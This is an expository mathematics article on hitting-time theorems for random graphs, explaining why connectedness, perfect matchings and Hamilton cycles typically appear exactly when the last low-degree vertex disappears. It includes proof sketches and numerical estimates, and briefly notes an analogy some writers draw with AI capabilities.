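# Hitting-time theorems for random graphs and the analogy with AI capabilities

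## What is a hitting time, and what do these theorems claim?

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two vertices. Random graph theory studies graphs produced by chance. One of its basic constructions starts with n vertices and no edges, then adds edges one at a time at random until every pair of vertices is joined. Early on, the graph consists of many small pieces. Much later it becomes connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, and later still it contains a closed tour that visits every vertex once. Hitting-time theorems identify when such properties first appear by matching a property of the whole graph with an event at a single vertex. For instance, with probability tending to 1 as n grows, the graph becomes connected exactly when the last vertex without an edge gets one.

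Some writers on artificial intelligence use this pattern as an analogy. In their view, a capability that needs many skills would appear abruptly, when a system acquires the last of them.

### Six vertices

The degree of a vertex is the number of edges at it, and the minimum degree of a graph is the smallest degree of any of its vertices. A ring of six vertices, numbered 1 to 6, has the edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. Every vertex has degree 2. The graph is connected, since one can walk along edges from any vertex to any other. The edges 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 form a perfect matching, which is a set of edges that covers every vertex exactly once. The ring itself is a Hamilton cycle, which is a cycle that visits every vertex exactly once.

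Deleting the edge 6–1 leaves a path, which is still connected and has the same perfect matching. It has no Hamilton cycle, because a cycle must enter and leave each vertex by different edges, and vertices 1 and 6 have only one edge each. Deleting 5–6 as well leaves vertex 6 isolated, meaning it has degree 0. The graph is then no longer connected, and it has no perfect matching because no edge covers vertex 6.

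Defects of this kind are local obstacles, because each is visible at one vertex and rules out a property of the whole graph. The local obstacle is an isolated vertex for connectedness and perfect matchings, and a vertex of degree 0 or 1 for Hamilton cycles.

A graph can be free of local obstacles and still lack the global property. For example, the six edges can form two separate triangles, one on vertices 1, 2 and 3 and the other on 4, 5 and 6. Every vertex has degree 2, as in the ring. But the graph is disconnected, the three vertices of each triangle cannot be split into pairs, and no cycle can include vertices from both triangles.

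### The random graph process

A graph on n vertices has N = n(n−1)/2 possible edges, or 15 when n is 6. The random graph process starts with no edges and adds one missing edge at each step, chosen uniformly at random, until every pair of vertices is joined. *Percolation on Finite Graphs* (Markbreit, 2026), notes from lectures by Michael Krivelevich, also gives an equivalent description, in which all N edges are shuffled and revealed in that order. The graph after m steps is usually called G(n,m). Every graph with m edges is equally likely to appear at that step, because exactly m!(N−m)! of the N! possible orders begin with its edges.

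G(n,p) is a closely related model in which each possible edge is present with probability p, independently of the others. Perkins (2024) connects it to the random graph process in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*. Each pair of vertices gets its own random number between 0 and 1, and the edge between them appears when p passes that number. As p rises from 0 to 1, the edges arrive one by one in a uniformly random order, just as they do in the random graph process. G(n,p) is easier to calculate with because its edges are independent, but the process holds more information, since only it can show whether two things happened when the same edge was added.

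A monotone property is one that a graph cannot lose when edges are added. Examples are being connected, having a perfect matching, having a Hamilton cycle, and having minimum degree at least 1 or at least 2. Having no cycle is not monotone. In any run of the process, a monotone property is absent up to some step and present from then on. Its hitting time is the number of edges in the graph when the property first appears. This number usually differs between runs, so the hitting time is a random quantity. τ₁ denotes the hitting time of minimum degree 1, and τ₂ that of minimum degree 2.

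Suppose the process on six vertices begins with the edges of the ring, in the order listed above. Vertex 6 stays isolated until the fifth edge, 5–6, which also makes the graph connected and completes a perfect matching. The sixth edge brings the minimum degree to 2 and closes the Hamilton cycle. Suppose instead that the process begins 1–2, 2–3, 1–3, 4–5, 5–6, 4–6. Again τ₁ is 5 and τ₂ is 6, but the graph does not become connected or have a perfect matching until the seventh edge, and it cannot have a Hamilton cycle before the eighth.

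So the coincidence can fail, and on six vertices it fails fairly often. If the minimum degree reaches 2 as early as the sixth edge, the graph must be one of 60 rings or one of 10 pairs of triangles. All 70 graphs are equally likely, so in one such case out of seven, the Hamilton cycle appears only after the minimum degree reaches 2. The theorems hold "with high probability", which means with probability tending to 1 as n grows, and this by itself guarantees nothing about any particular n.

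### The three theorems

With that understood, the theorems are short. Each of these holds with high probability in the random graph process:

1. The hitting time of connectedness equals τ₁.
2. If n is even, the hitting time of a perfect matching equals τ₁.
3. The hitting time of a Hamilton cycle equals τ₂.

One direction of each theorem is almost immediate. A graph with an isolated vertex is not connected and has no perfect matching, and a graph with a vertex of degree 1 has no Hamilton cycle. The global property therefore cannot appear before the last local obstacle disappears, whatever the order of the edges and however small the graph. In *Long paths and Hamiltonicity in random graphs*, Krivelevich (2015) treats the other direction as the main point, which is that the property typically appears no later than that moment.

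That other direction is a strong claim. A graph with minimum degree 2 need not have a Hamilton cycle, as the two triangles show, and large graphs can fail in far more ways than small ones. A graph on a thousand vertices with no isolated vertex could still be split into two halves, or into hundreds of pieces. By the theorem on connectedness, the graph is connected as soon as the last isolated vertex gets its edge. The three properties have different proofs, and the one for Hamilton cycles is much harder than the one for connectedness.

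We can estimate roughly when these moments come from G(n,p), where a given vertex is isolated with probability close to exp(−pn). The expected number of isolated vertices is therefore about n·exp(−pn), which falls to 1 when p is (ln n)/n. This corresponds to about (n/2) ln n edges in the process. For n = 1,000, that is about 3,450 of the 499,500 possible edges. The average vertex then has nearly seven edges, but one may still have none. Park (2023), in *Threshold phenomena for random discrete structures*, compares this to collecting coupons from cereal boxes, where much of the buying goes to finding the last few of n coupon types. Reaching minimum degree 2 takes a little longer, about (n/2)(ln n + ln ln n) edges, or about 4,420 for n = 1,000.

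These are typical values, and individual runs can differ from them widely. Erdős and Rényi (1959) showed in *On random graphs I* that the probability that the graph is connected by the time it has (n/2) ln n + xn edges tends to exp(−exp(−2x)) as n grows. For n = 1,000, this formula implies that about nine runs in ten become connected between roughly 2,900 and 4,900 edges. Within a single run, though, the edge that joins the last isolated vertex to another vertex typically also makes the whole graph connected.

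### Sharp thresholds, coincidences and jumps

Discussions of sudden change often confuse three claims: that a property has a sharp threshold, that two events happen at the same time, and that a measured quantity takes a large jump. The hitting-time theorems make the second claim.

Thresholds can be weak or sharp. Béla Bollobás and Andrew Thomason proved in the 1980s that a weak threshold exists for every monotone graph property that the empty graph lacks and the complete graph has. This means the property's probability goes from near 0 to near 1 as the edge probability p passes through some order of magnitude. The short modern proof overlays independent copies of the random graph. If one copy has the property with probability 1/2, then at least one of five copies has it with probability 31/32. The five copies combined are no denser than a single random graph with edge probability 5p, so that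 graph has the property with probability at least 31/32. A sharp threshold is an edge density such that the property is almost surely absent any fixed percentage below it and almost surely present any fixed percentage above it.

Containing a triangle is a monotone property without a sharp threshold. Perkins calculates that when p = c/n, the number of triangles approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean c³/6, so the chance of at least one triangle is about 15% at c = 1, 74% at c = 2 and 99% at c = 3. This threshold is called coarse because, however large n is, the density has to double or triple before the property goes from unlikely to nearly certain. Connectedness has a sharp threshold. When p = (ln n + c)/n, the probability that the graph is connected tends to exp(−exp(−c)), so the transition happens over a range of p whose width is of order 1/n around (ln n)/n. As n grows,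 that width becomes negligible relative to (ln n)/n, but only slowly. With a million vertices, raising the probability of connectedness from 7% to 95% still requires about 31% more edges.

A coincidence of hitting times does not imply a sharp threshold, as an example adapted from Park shows. Take a square with one diagonal, and the same figure with a tail, which is an extra edge from one of its vertices to a fifth vertex. The figure with the tail cannot appear before the plain one. The plain figure first appears when p is of the order of n^(−4/5). Each vertex then has around n^(1/5) edges, so, as Park notes, a copy of the plain figure, if there is one, typically has many tails. The two figures therefore appear at the same edge with high probability. Yet the threshold for both is coarse, as one would expect of a property that a small piece of the graph decides, so the density at which they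 appear together varies widely.

Recent work on less uniform random graphs also treats the two questions separately. *Graphon hitting times* (Gacitúa Fuentes, Kiwi and Pavez-Signé, 2026) studies networks in which some kinds of vertex have far fewer links than others. It proves that, under broad conditions, these networks still become connected at the same moment they reach minimum degree 1. Determining whether this common hitting time falls within a narrow window requires a separate criterion.

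Two properties can also have the same sharp threshold without having the same hitting time. Connectedness and the existence of a Hamilton cycle both have a sharp threshold at (ln n)/n, because the extra ln ln n term for Hamilton cycles becomes negligible beside ln n. But their hitting times are about (n/2) ln ln n edges apart, which is close to a thousand edges when n is 1,000. This is why *The hitting time of nice factors* (2024) discusses the coincidence of hitting times for perfect matchings under the heading "Sharper than sharp thresholds". Alon and Krivelevich (2018) make a related point in *Random graph's Hamiltonicity is strongly tied to its minimum degree*: the threshold for Hamilton cycles in G(n,p) follows directly from the hitting-time theorem, which is therefore the stronger result.

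Like every monotone property, connectedness appears at a single edge in every run, but how much changes at that edge depends on what one measures. Erdős and Rényi's 1959 proof shows that just before the graph becomes connected, it typically consists of one connected piece with n − 1 vertices and a single isolated vertex. The connecting edge then enlarges the biggest piece by one vertex. Similarly, just before the first perfect matching appears, the graph already has a matching that covers all but two vertices.

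How much changes when the first Hamilton cycle appears depends on what is measured. The cycle must use the newest edge, and without that edge it is a path through all n vertices, so the longest path was already that long one step earlier. But according to *On the number of Hamilton cycles in sparse random graphs* (2012), the edge that brings the minimum degree to 2 typically raises the number of Hamilton cycles from zero to about ((ln n)/e)^n, up to a correction factor per vertex that tends to 1. For n = 1,000, the main term has more than 400 digits.

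A natural quantity does change sharply in the random graph process, but this happens when p passes 1/n, long before the last isolated vertex disappears. The largest connected piece then grows from the order of ln n vertices to a fixed fraction of all n, which Park describes as a "sudden jump". The removal of a last local obstacle doesn't trigger this jump, and most of the isolated vertices remain afterward.

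### Early history

Sources disagree about who first proved these theorems. Erdős and Rényi asked about the edge-by-edge process in 1959, in the last of their four questions, and the coincidence for connectedness is implicit in their argument. Perkins credits them with the theorem, whereas Markbreit credits Bollobás and Thomason, whose 1985 paper covers a family of such results. For every fixed k, the edge that brings the minimum degree to k also makes the graph k-connected, meaning that it stays connected if any k − 1 vertices are deleted. For perfect matchings, Erdős and Rényi found the threshold in a 1966 paper. Park attributes the hitting-time version to that paper too, while Markbreit again credits Bollobás and Thomason. For Hamilton cycles, Lajos Pósa located the threshold up to a constant factor in 1976, and János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi determined it precisely in 1983. *Building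 graphs with high minimum degree on a budget* (2024) also credits Komlós and Szemerédi with the hitting-time theorem, along with A. D. Korshunov, who worked independently and published in 1977. The more common attribution, which Krivelevich follows, is to Bollobás in 1984 and to Miklós Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi in 1985.

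## Why is the graph connected once its last isolated vertex disappears?

The proof of connectedness uses a count of isolated vertices to locate the moment when the last one disappears. A second count shows that, around that moment, there are almost certainly no larger components outside the main one, so only an isolated vertex can still keep the graph disconnected.

### Locating the moment

After m steps of the random graph process, the edge density p is about 2m/n². The expected number of isolated vertices, n·exp(−pn), is therefore about n·exp(−2m/n).

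If we write the number of edges as m = n(ln n + c)/2, c measures how far m is from (n/2) ln n, in units of n/2 edges. The expected number of isolated vertices is then e^(−c), which is about 7.4 at c = −2, 1 at c = 0 and about 0.14 at c = 2. In a graph on 1,000 vertices, going from c = −2 to c = 2 means adding 2,000 edges.

If the expected number of isolated vertices is small, isolated vertices are unlikely, because the probability of having at least one cannot exceed the expected number. But a large expected number doesn't guarantee that they are likely, since it could come from a few rare runs with very many isolated vertices while most runs had none. To rule this out, Filmus (2019), in *Random Graphs*, counts sets of isolated vertices as well as single ones. Let λ = e^(−c). There are about n^j/j! sets of j vertices, and all j vertices of a given set are isolated with probability close to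 (λ/n)^j, because two vertices share only one possible edge, which makes the events almost independent. So the expected number of sets of j isolated vertices tends to λ^j/j!.

These values imply that the number of isolated vertices approaches a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the usual distribution for a count of many rare and nearly independent events. We can find the probability that there are none by inclusion–exclusion, starting from 1, subtracting the expected number of isolated vertices, adding back the expected number of pairs, subtracting the expected number of triples, and so on. This gives 1 − λ + λ²/2 − λ³/6 + …, the series for exp(−λ). Erdős and Rényi used this method in 1959. Stopping the sum early gives answers that are alternately too high and too low, so the true probability is always between two consecutive partial sums.

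The probability of having no isolated vertex therefore tends to exp(−e^(−c)). Because isolated vertices turn out to be the only obstacle to connectivity, this is also the limiting probability that the graph is connected. Erdős and Rényi's formula has e^(−2c) in place of e^(−c) because they counted extra edges in units of n instead of n/2. At c = 0, the process has no isolated vertex in about 37% of runs, exactly one in 37%, two in 18%, and three or more in 8%.

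Solving exp(−e^(−c)) = 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 gives c = −1.10, 0.37 and 2.97. The table turns these values into numbers of edges.

| Vertices | 5% of runs connected by | 50% by | 95% by | Width of the 5–95% range, relative to the 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,905 edges | 3,637 edges | 4,939 edges | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.36 million | 7.09 million | 8.39 million | 29% |

These estimates are all asymptotic, but they are fairly accurate at n = 1,000. With 3,454 edges, the formula gives 1 as the expected number of isolated vertices, and the exact value is 0.97.

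The range from 5% to 95% always spans about 4.07 units of c, or roughly 2n edges, while the total number of edges needed grows like (n/2) ln n. The relative width is therefore close to 4.07/ln n, which falls to 10% only when the graph has about 3 × 10^17 vertices.

### Why the last few vertices take so long

Suppose j isolated vertices remain. About jn of the roughly n²/2 missing edges touch one of them, so the next edge touches one with probability about 2j/n, and the average wait is about n/(2j) edges. In a graph on 1,000 vertices, the average wait is about 50 edges when ten isolated vertices remain, 250 when two remain, and 500 when one remains.

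This is the coupon-collecting pattern again. In a footnote to their theorem, Erdős and Rényi noted a similar parallel with a known result about how many of n boxes stay empty when balls land in them at random. An edge is like two balls, one for each end.

Adding up the waits gives (n/2)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is about 3,743 edges for n = 1,000. Early on, many edges remove two isolated vertices at once, but this hardly changes the total because each edge still removes 2j/n of them on average. The first 350 edges or so give half of the vertices an edge. Removing the last ten isolated vertices takes nearly 1,500 edges, and the last one alone takes about 500, or 13% of the total. With a million vertices, the last one still takes 7% of the total.

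The last wait is also the most variable. It has roughly a geometric distribution, like the number of throws until a die shows a six, and at n = 1,000 it exceeds 1,500 edges in one run out of twenty. It accounts for about 60% of the variance of the total. Because this wait has a spread of order n edges, the moment of connection does too, which makes it hard to predict even in large graphs.

### Ruling out every other piece

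Suppose a graph has no isolated vertices but is still disconnected. Its smallest component, or connected piece, has at least 2 vertices, and it has at most n/2 because another component is at least as large. So it is enough to show that components with between 2 and n/2 vertices are unlikely.

The calculation is simplest in G(n,p), with p = (ln n + c)/n. For k vertices to form a component, they must be connected to each other and must have no edge to the other n − k vertices. If they are connected, they contain a spanning tree, which is a set of k − 1 edges that links all k vertices without forming a cycle. By a formula of Arthur Cayley's there are k^(k−2) possible trees on k given vertices, and each is present with probability p^(k−1). All k(n−k) possible edges to the rest of the graph are absent with probability (1−p)^(k(n−k)). Multiplying by the number of ways to choose the k vertices,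 which is the binomial coefficient C(n,k), gives an upper bound for the expected number of components of size k:

C(n,k) · k^(k−2) · p^(k−1) · (1−p)^(k(n−k))

It is only an upper bound because a component with several spanning trees enters the count several times.

For k = 2 the component is an isolated edge, with two vertices joined to each other and to nothing else. At c = 0 there are about n²/2 pairs of vertices. Each pair is joined with probability (ln n)/n, and the probability that neither vertex has any other edge is about 1/n², so the expected number of isolated edges is about (ln n)/(2n). For n = 1,000 this is about 0.0035, while the expected number of isolated vertices is 1. For k = 3 the bound is ½((ln n)/n)², or about 1/42,000 for the same n.

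The estimate falls steeply because each additional vertex multiplies it by three factors. There are about n ways to choose the vertex. The probability that it has no edges to vertices outside the component is about 1/n, which cancels the first factor. The vertex must also be joined to the rest of the component, which takes one more edge and contributes a factor of order (ln n)/n. An isolated vertex is the only component that needs no internal edge, so isolated vertices outlast every other kind of small component.

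For larger k, a vertex in the component has fewer possible edges to the outside, so this reasoning needs adjusting. At k = n/2, only half of a vertex's possible edges lead out, and the probability that all of them are absent is about 1/√n instead of 1/n. Filmus shows that this is still small enough, because for every k up to n/2 the bound is at most a constant times n, multiplied by the k-th power of a quantity of order (ln n)/√n. From k = 5 onward, each term is much smaller than 1/n, and there are fewer than n terms, so their sum tends to 0. The terms for k = 2, 3 and 4 each tend to 0 as well.

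A split into two large parts is the least likely way for the graph to be disconnected. For n = 1,000 and c = 0, there are about 10^299 ways to choose 500 of the vertices, but a split requires all 250,000 possible edges between the halves to be absent, which has probability around 10^(−753). The calculation depends on every set of vertices having many possible edges to the rest. It fails in an example from Gacitúa Fuentes and colleagues, where the only edges allowed are those inside two halves and a single edge between them.

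So for any fixed c, the graph with high probability consists of one large component and perhaps some isolated vertices. Erdős and Rényi proved this as a lemma, which they called "rather surprising", and derived all four theorems of their 1959 paper from it. *A random walk among random graphs* (2024), a set of lecture notes, calls this structure the core property. According to the notes, the graph acquires it at about half the edge density needed for connectedness. After that, the graph becomes connected almost entirely through isolated vertices joining the large component.

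### From a fixed step to a random one

The argument so far is incomplete because it applies to the graph after a fixed number of edges, whereas the last isolated vertex disappears at a random step. A structure that is very likely to be present at each fixed step could still be absent at that random step.

Adding up the failure probabilities over all steps at which the last isolated vertex might disappear does not repair the argument, because the sum is too large to be a useful bound. At n = 1,000, there are about 2,000 steps between the 5% and 95% points. Even at 0.35% a step, the sum is 7, and a probability can't exceed 1. The sum is so large because failures come in long runs. An isolated edge lasts for about n/4 steps on average, or 250 steps here, and the sum includes every one of them.

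Checking the structure at the start of the range is also not enough, because adding an edge can destroy it. If a graph consists of one large component and some isolated vertices, an edge between two of the isolated vertices creates a second component with more than one vertex.

The solution is to look for the events that would create a new piece. Markbreit's notes take a window of c from −ln ln n to +ln ln n. The expected number of isolated vertices is about ln n at the start of this window and 1/ln n at the end. Three statements then hold with high probability:

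1. At the start of the window there is at least one isolated vertex but no more than (ln n)² of them, and all other vertices form a single component.
2. At the end of the window there are no isolated vertices.
3. No edge added during the window joins two of the vertices that were isolated at its start.

If all three hold, the theorem follows without any further probabilistic argument. Each vertex that was isolated at the start gets an edge by the end, and this edge must connect it to the large component. The isolated vertices therefore join the component one by one. The edge that joins the last of them both raises the minimum degree to 1 and makes the graph connected.

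The earlier count of components also works at the start of the window. The expected number of isolated edges there is about (ln n)³/(2n), which is larger than at c = 0 but still tends to 0. The argument must also pass from G(n,p) to the process. Markbreit's notes show that an event's probability after m steps of the process is at most 6√m times its probability in G(n,p) with matching density. The bound for the unwanted components is of order n^(−0.6) and m is of order n ln n, so the product tends to 0.

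The statement about edges between isolated vertices follows from a short calculation. At most (ln n)² vertices are isolated at the start, so fewer than (ln n)⁴/2 of the nearly n²/2 missing edges join two of them. The chance of choosing such an edge is therefore at most about (ln n)⁴/n² at each step. The window has about n ln ln n steps, so the chance of choosing one at any point in the window is at most of order (ln n)⁴(ln ln n)/n, which tends to 0. Summing over steps is safe here because each unwanted edge arrives only once. The calculation depends on edges being chosen uniformly, since a rule that favored isolated vertices could easily join them to each other.

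*A random walk among random graphs* reaches the same conclusion starting earlier, at two-thirds of the critical density, when about n^(1/3) vertices are still isolated. It considers the first edge that each of these vertices gains. The other end of that edge is equally likely to be any other vertex, and nearly all vertices belong to the core. The expected number of isolated vertices whose first edge ends outside the core is at most n^(−1/6), so with high probability they all attach directly to the core.

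These bounds are strong enough to prove a limit theorem but are of little use for graphs of moderate size. At n = 1,000, Markbreit's window extends from about 2,485 to 4,416 edges, and about 13% of runs are still disconnected at the end of it. The bound on edges between isolated vertices is more than 4 at this size and about 0.1 for a million vertices.

The two hitting times coincide far more reliably than these figures suggest, since two isolated vertices that join each other usually become attached to the large component well before the last isolated vertex does. The expected number of isolated edges left when the last isolated vertex disappears gives a rough estimate of the true failure rate. Near the threshold, the expected number of isolated edges is about (ln n)·e^(−2c)/(2n). The random moment of disappearance follows the double-exponential law, so e^(−2c) averages 2 and the estimate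 is about (ln n)/n. This suggests that the two hitting times differ in roughly 0.7% of runs at n = 1,000, and in about one run in 70,000 at n = 1,000,000.

### One edge earlier

At n = 1,000, the graph spends about 500 steps on average in its last state before connection, with a single isolated vertex outside the large component. Until an edge reaches that vertex, every new edge falls inside the large component and leaves the graph disconnected. *Connectivity* (Frieze and Karoński, 2023) describes the final step as the last isolated vertex joining the giant component, the usual name for the large one.

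Erdős and Rényi used this picture to find the distribution of the connecting step. For the graph to become connected at a given step, it must have exactly one isolated vertex beforehand, which has probability close to e^(−c)·exp(−e^(−c)). The new edge must then join that vertex to one of the other n − 1, which has probability close to 2/n. The product of these probabilities is largest at c = 0, where it is only about 0.07% for n = 1,000. The exact step is therefore very hard to predict, even though the connecting edge will almost certainly join the last isolated vertex to the rest of the graph.

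### Higher connectivity

When the graph first becomes connected, the last vertex to join has only one edge, so deleting its neighbour would isolate it again. Stronger forms of connectedness exclude this. A k-connected graph stays connected after the loss of any k − 1 vertices, and a k-edge-connected graph stays connected after the loss of any k − 1 edges. Just as an isolated vertex prevents ordinary connectedness, a vertex with fewer than k edges prevents both of these stronger forms, because deleting its neighbours or its edges isolates it.

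*On the strength of connectedness of a random graph* (Erdős and Rényi, 1961) shows when this obstacle disappears. With (n/2)(ln n + (k−1) ln ln n + c) edges, the probability that the minimum degree is at least k tends to exp(−e^(−c)/(k−1)!), and so do the probabilities that the graph is k-connected and k-edge-connected. For k = 1 this is the earlier formula.

The extra term (k−1) ln ln n comes from the number of vertices that are one edge short of k. Near the threshold, the average degree is about ln n, and vertices with exactly k−1 edges outnumber isolated ones by a factor of about (ln n)^(k−1)/(k−1)!. Increasing the average degree by 1 divides both counts by about e. Eliminating the vertices with k−1 edges therefore takes an average degree about (k−1) ln ln n higher than eliminating the isolated ones, and the factor 1/(k−1)! remains in the formula.

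The proof resembles the one for ordinary connectedness. Suppose that deleting some r vertices splits the graph and that deleting fewer would not. Erdős and Rényi showed that, with high probability, one of the two parts is a single vertex whose neighbours were exactly the r deleted vertices. A split in which both parts have more than one vertex is unlikely, for the same reason that isolated edges are rarer than isolated vertices.

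Two events can have equal limiting probabilities without happening at the same step. Ivchenko (1973), in *The Strength of Connectivity of a Random Graph*, studied the random moment when the graph first becomes k-connected. Bollobás and Thomason's hitting-time theorem shows that, with high probability, the graph becomes both k-connected and k-edge-connected at the step when its minimum degree reaches k. *Hitting time results for Maker-Breaker games* (2010) gives their theorem for every k from 1 to n − 1, so k can change as n grows. Diskin and Geisler (2024), in *Minimum degree k and k-connectedness usually arrive together*, extend the result for fixed k to many host graphs sparser than the complete graph.

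### How many edges can be lost?

Removing the last edge added to a graph that has just become connected disconnects it again. Haller and Trujić (2018), in *On resilience of connectivity in the evolution of random graphs*, show that the graph can still withstand many deletions if they are limited at each vertex. At the step when the last isolated vertex disappears, the graph with high probability stays connected even if an adversary deletes edges throughout it, as long as the share deleted at each vertex is no more than a fixed fraction smaller than one-half.

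The adversary must remove less than half of the edges at each vertex, so vertices of degree 1 and 2 keep all their edges. A vertex with three or four edges can lose one, and a vertex with nine can lose four. In a large graph, the adversary can remove almost half of all edges, in the most damaging pattern this limit allows, and still fail to disconnect the graph.

One-half is the best possible constant, as the complete graph suggests. If we divide its vertices into two equal groups, slightly more than half of the edges at each vertex lead to the other group, so an adversary who may delete just over half of the edges at each vertex can separate the groups.

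The largest component has this robustness from about (n ln n)/6 edges onward, a third of the way to connectedness. Before that point the graph contains cherries, in which two vertices of degree 1 hang from the same vertex of degree 3. The adversary may delete one of the three edges at that vertex, and deleting the one that leads to the rest of the component cuts off all three vertices. A cherry requires three vertices to lack nearly all their possible edges, which becomes too rare after that point.

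Haller and Trujić also could not sum their bound on the failure probability over all steps, because the bound for a single step is too weak. They instead divided the process into batches of εn ln n edges, where ε is a small constant, and proved the property for all graphs in a batch at once. A constant number of batches covers the critical period, and after that the single-step bound is strong enough to sum.

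For k-connectedness with k at least 3, the same rule would let the adversary delete too many edges at vertices of low degree. Deleting one edge at a vertex of degree 3, for example, leaves it with two, so the graph is no longer 3-connected. Haller and Trujić therefore add the condition that every vertex must keep at least k edges. Then the graph at the step when its minimum degree reaches k stays k-connected after the deletions with high probability, again provided the permitted share is below one-half by a fixed amount.

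## Why does a perfect matching arrive at the same moment?

The theorem on perfect matchings makes a stronger claim than the one on connectedness, because a connected graph need not have a perfect matching. In a star, one central vertex has an edge to every other vertex, and there are no other edges. A star on 1,000 vertices is connected and has no isolated vertex, but its largest matching is a single edge, which misses 998 vertices, because all the edges meet at the centre. The proof must therefore rule out small components and also show that no group of vertices inside the large component relies on too few neighbours.

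### Hall's condition

The proof is simplest for bipartite graphs, whose vertices are split into two sides, with every edge running from one side to the other. Suppose each side has n vertices, and the process adds the n² possible edges in random order. If three vertices on the left have only two neighbours between them, one of the three must go without a partner. More generally, a perfect matching is impossible if any set of vertices on one side has fewer neighbours than members. Hall's theorem, first published in 1935, shows that nothing else can prevent one. So a perfect matching exists exactly when every set on one side has at least as many neighbours as members, a requirement called Hall's condition (*Eigenvalue degeneracy in sparse random matrices*, 2026).

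The same paper shows that any n² − n + 1 edges contain a perfect matching, whatever order they arrive in. One edge fewer is not always enough, since n² − n edges can leave a vertex isolated. For n = 1,000, the guarantee requires 999,001 of the million possible edges, whereas in the random process the expected number of isolated vertices falls to 1 after only about 7,600 edges.

Hall's condition covers 2^n sets on each side, far too many to check one by one, so the proof deals only with a smallest set S, on either side, that violates the condition. If S has one member, that member is an isolated vertex. When S has k ≥ 2 members, *On a perfect matching in a random bipartite digraph* (2019) uses three properties that S must have.

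First, S has exactly k − 1 neighbours. It has fewer than k because it violates the condition. Since S is a smallest violating set, removing one vertex leaves k − 1 vertices that satisfy the condition, so they have at least k − 1 neighbours.

Second, every neighbour of S has edges to at least two members of S. If a neighbour had an edge to only one member, dropping that member would leave k − 1 vertices with at most k − 2 neighbours, which is a smaller violating set.

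Third, k is at most (n+1)/2. On the other side, n − k + 1 vertices have no edge to S, so all their neighbours are among the n − k vertices on S's side that are outside S. These n − k + 1 vertices therefore also violate the condition, and S is no larger than this set, so k ≤ n − k + 1.

### Counting the violating sets

Suppose each possible edge is present with probability p. There are C(n,k) ways to choose S and C(n,k−1) ways to choose its neighbours. A given neighbour has edges to at least two members of S with probability at most C(k,2)·p². The k(n−k+1) possible edges from S to all other vertices must be absent. Since S can be on either side, the expected number of smallest violating sets of size k is at most

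2 · C(n,k) · C(n,k−1) · (C(k,2)·p²)^(k−1) · (1−p)^(k(n−k+1))

For k = 1, the bound is 2n(1−p)^n, the expected number of isolated vertices, which is about 2 when p = (ln n)/n. At that p, the bound is about (ln n)²/n for k = 2 and 1.5(ln n)⁴/n² for k = 3, or 0.048 and 0.0034 when n = 1,000.

Raising k by 1 adds one vertex to S and one to its neighbours, which gives about n² more choices. It also requires two more edges, with probability p², and nearly n more missing edges, with probability about 1/n. Together these changes multiply the bound by something of order (ln n)²/n. When S is large, each increase in k adds fewer missing edges, but for every k up to (n+1)/2 the bound is still at most a constant times n, multiplied by the k-th power of a quantity of order (ln n)²/√n. The sum over these k from 3 upward therefore tends to 0. The term for k = 2 also tends to 0.

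As with connectedness, a count at one fixed density is not enough, but here a single count can cover a whole window of densities. We give each possible edge its own random number, as in the link between G(n,p) and the process, and raise p from (ln n − ln ln n)/n to (ln n + ln ln n)/n. With high probability, the last isolated vertex disappears in this window. If S is a smallest violating set at any point in the window, the edges it lacks at that point were also missing at the start, and the edges it has are still present at the end. So we can use the starting density for the missing edges and the final density for the present ones. The probabilities still multiply because they concern different edges.

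For k = 2 the new bound is about (ln n)⁴/n, which tends to 0, and so does the sum over larger k. So with high probability, every smallest violating set is an isolated vertex throughout the window. When the last isolated vertex gains an edge, Hall's condition holds and the graph has a perfect matching.

### Which obstacle goes last?

When k = 2, the violating set consists of two vertices of degree 1 that share their only neighbour. The neighbour can be matched with only one of them. Such a pair also prevents a perfect matching in an ordinary random graph, whose vertices aren't split into two sides. There are about n²/2 ways to choose the pair and n ways to choose the neighbour, so the expected number of pairs is about n(np)²e^(−2np)/2. This number becomes small once np passes roughly (ln n)/2 + ln ln n, whereas isolated vertices last until np is near ln n.

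The table compares this defect with others, giving the approximate number of edges at which the expected number of each falls to 1.

| Defect | Expected number | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated vertex | n·e^(−np) | 3,450 edges | 6.91 million | Connectedness and perfect matching |
| Two degree-1 vertices with the same neighbour | n(np)²e^(−2np)/2 | 2,320 | 4.36 million | Perfect matching |
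| Isolated edge | n(np)e^(−2np)/2 | 1,890 | 3.79 million | Connectedness |
| Component of three vertices | n(np)²e^(−3np)/2 | 1,370 | 2.76 million | Connectedness and perfect matching |

Each property has several local obstacles, and the hitting-time theorem depends on which disappears last. The order depends mainly on the exponents in their expected counts. Isolated vertices disappear last because each requires only about n missing edges, while the other obstacles require about 2n or 3n. The factors of np in the expected counts change the timing only by terms of order ln ln n.

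When the expected number of these pairs falls to 1, a graph on 1,000 vertices still has about ten isolated vertices, and a graph on a million vertices has about 160. Even so, the coincidence is less reliable for matchings than for connectedness. The rough estimate used earlier for isolated edges gives a failure rate of about (ln n)²/n for matchings, which is roughly 5% of runs at n = 1,000 (against 0.7% for connectedness) and one run in 5,000 at n = 1,000,000.

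In *On Matchings and Hamiltonian Cycles in Random Graphs*, Bollobás and Frieze (1983) chose a graph uniformly from all n-vertex graphs with (n/4) ln n + (n/2) ln ln n + cn edges and no isolated vertices. The probability that it has a perfect matching tends to exp(−e^(−4c)/8), which is about 40% at c = −0.5, 88% at c = 0 and 98% at c = 0.5. The term e^(−4c)/8 is the limit of the expected number of pairs of degree-one vertices with a shared neighbour, so whether a perfect matching exists now depends on whether the graph contains such a pair. Such graphs are very unusual, because an ordinary random graph with that many edges has about √n/ln n isolated vertices when c = 0.

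Isolated vertices remain the main obstacle far beyond the critical density. Alon and Krivelevich sketch a proof that, for even n and every choice of p, the probability of having no perfect matching is 1 + o(1) times the probability of having an isolated vertex, where o(1) is a term that tends to 0. For example, at p = 2(ln n)/n, the expected number of isolated vertices is about 1/n, while the expected number of pairs of degree-one vertices with the same neighbor is far smaller, about 2(ln n)²/n³.

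### Graphs without two sides

Hall's condition does not guarantee a perfect matching in a general graph. The two separate triangles from earlier satisfy it, if we count neighbours inside a set, but they have no perfect matching because each triangle has an odd number of vertices.

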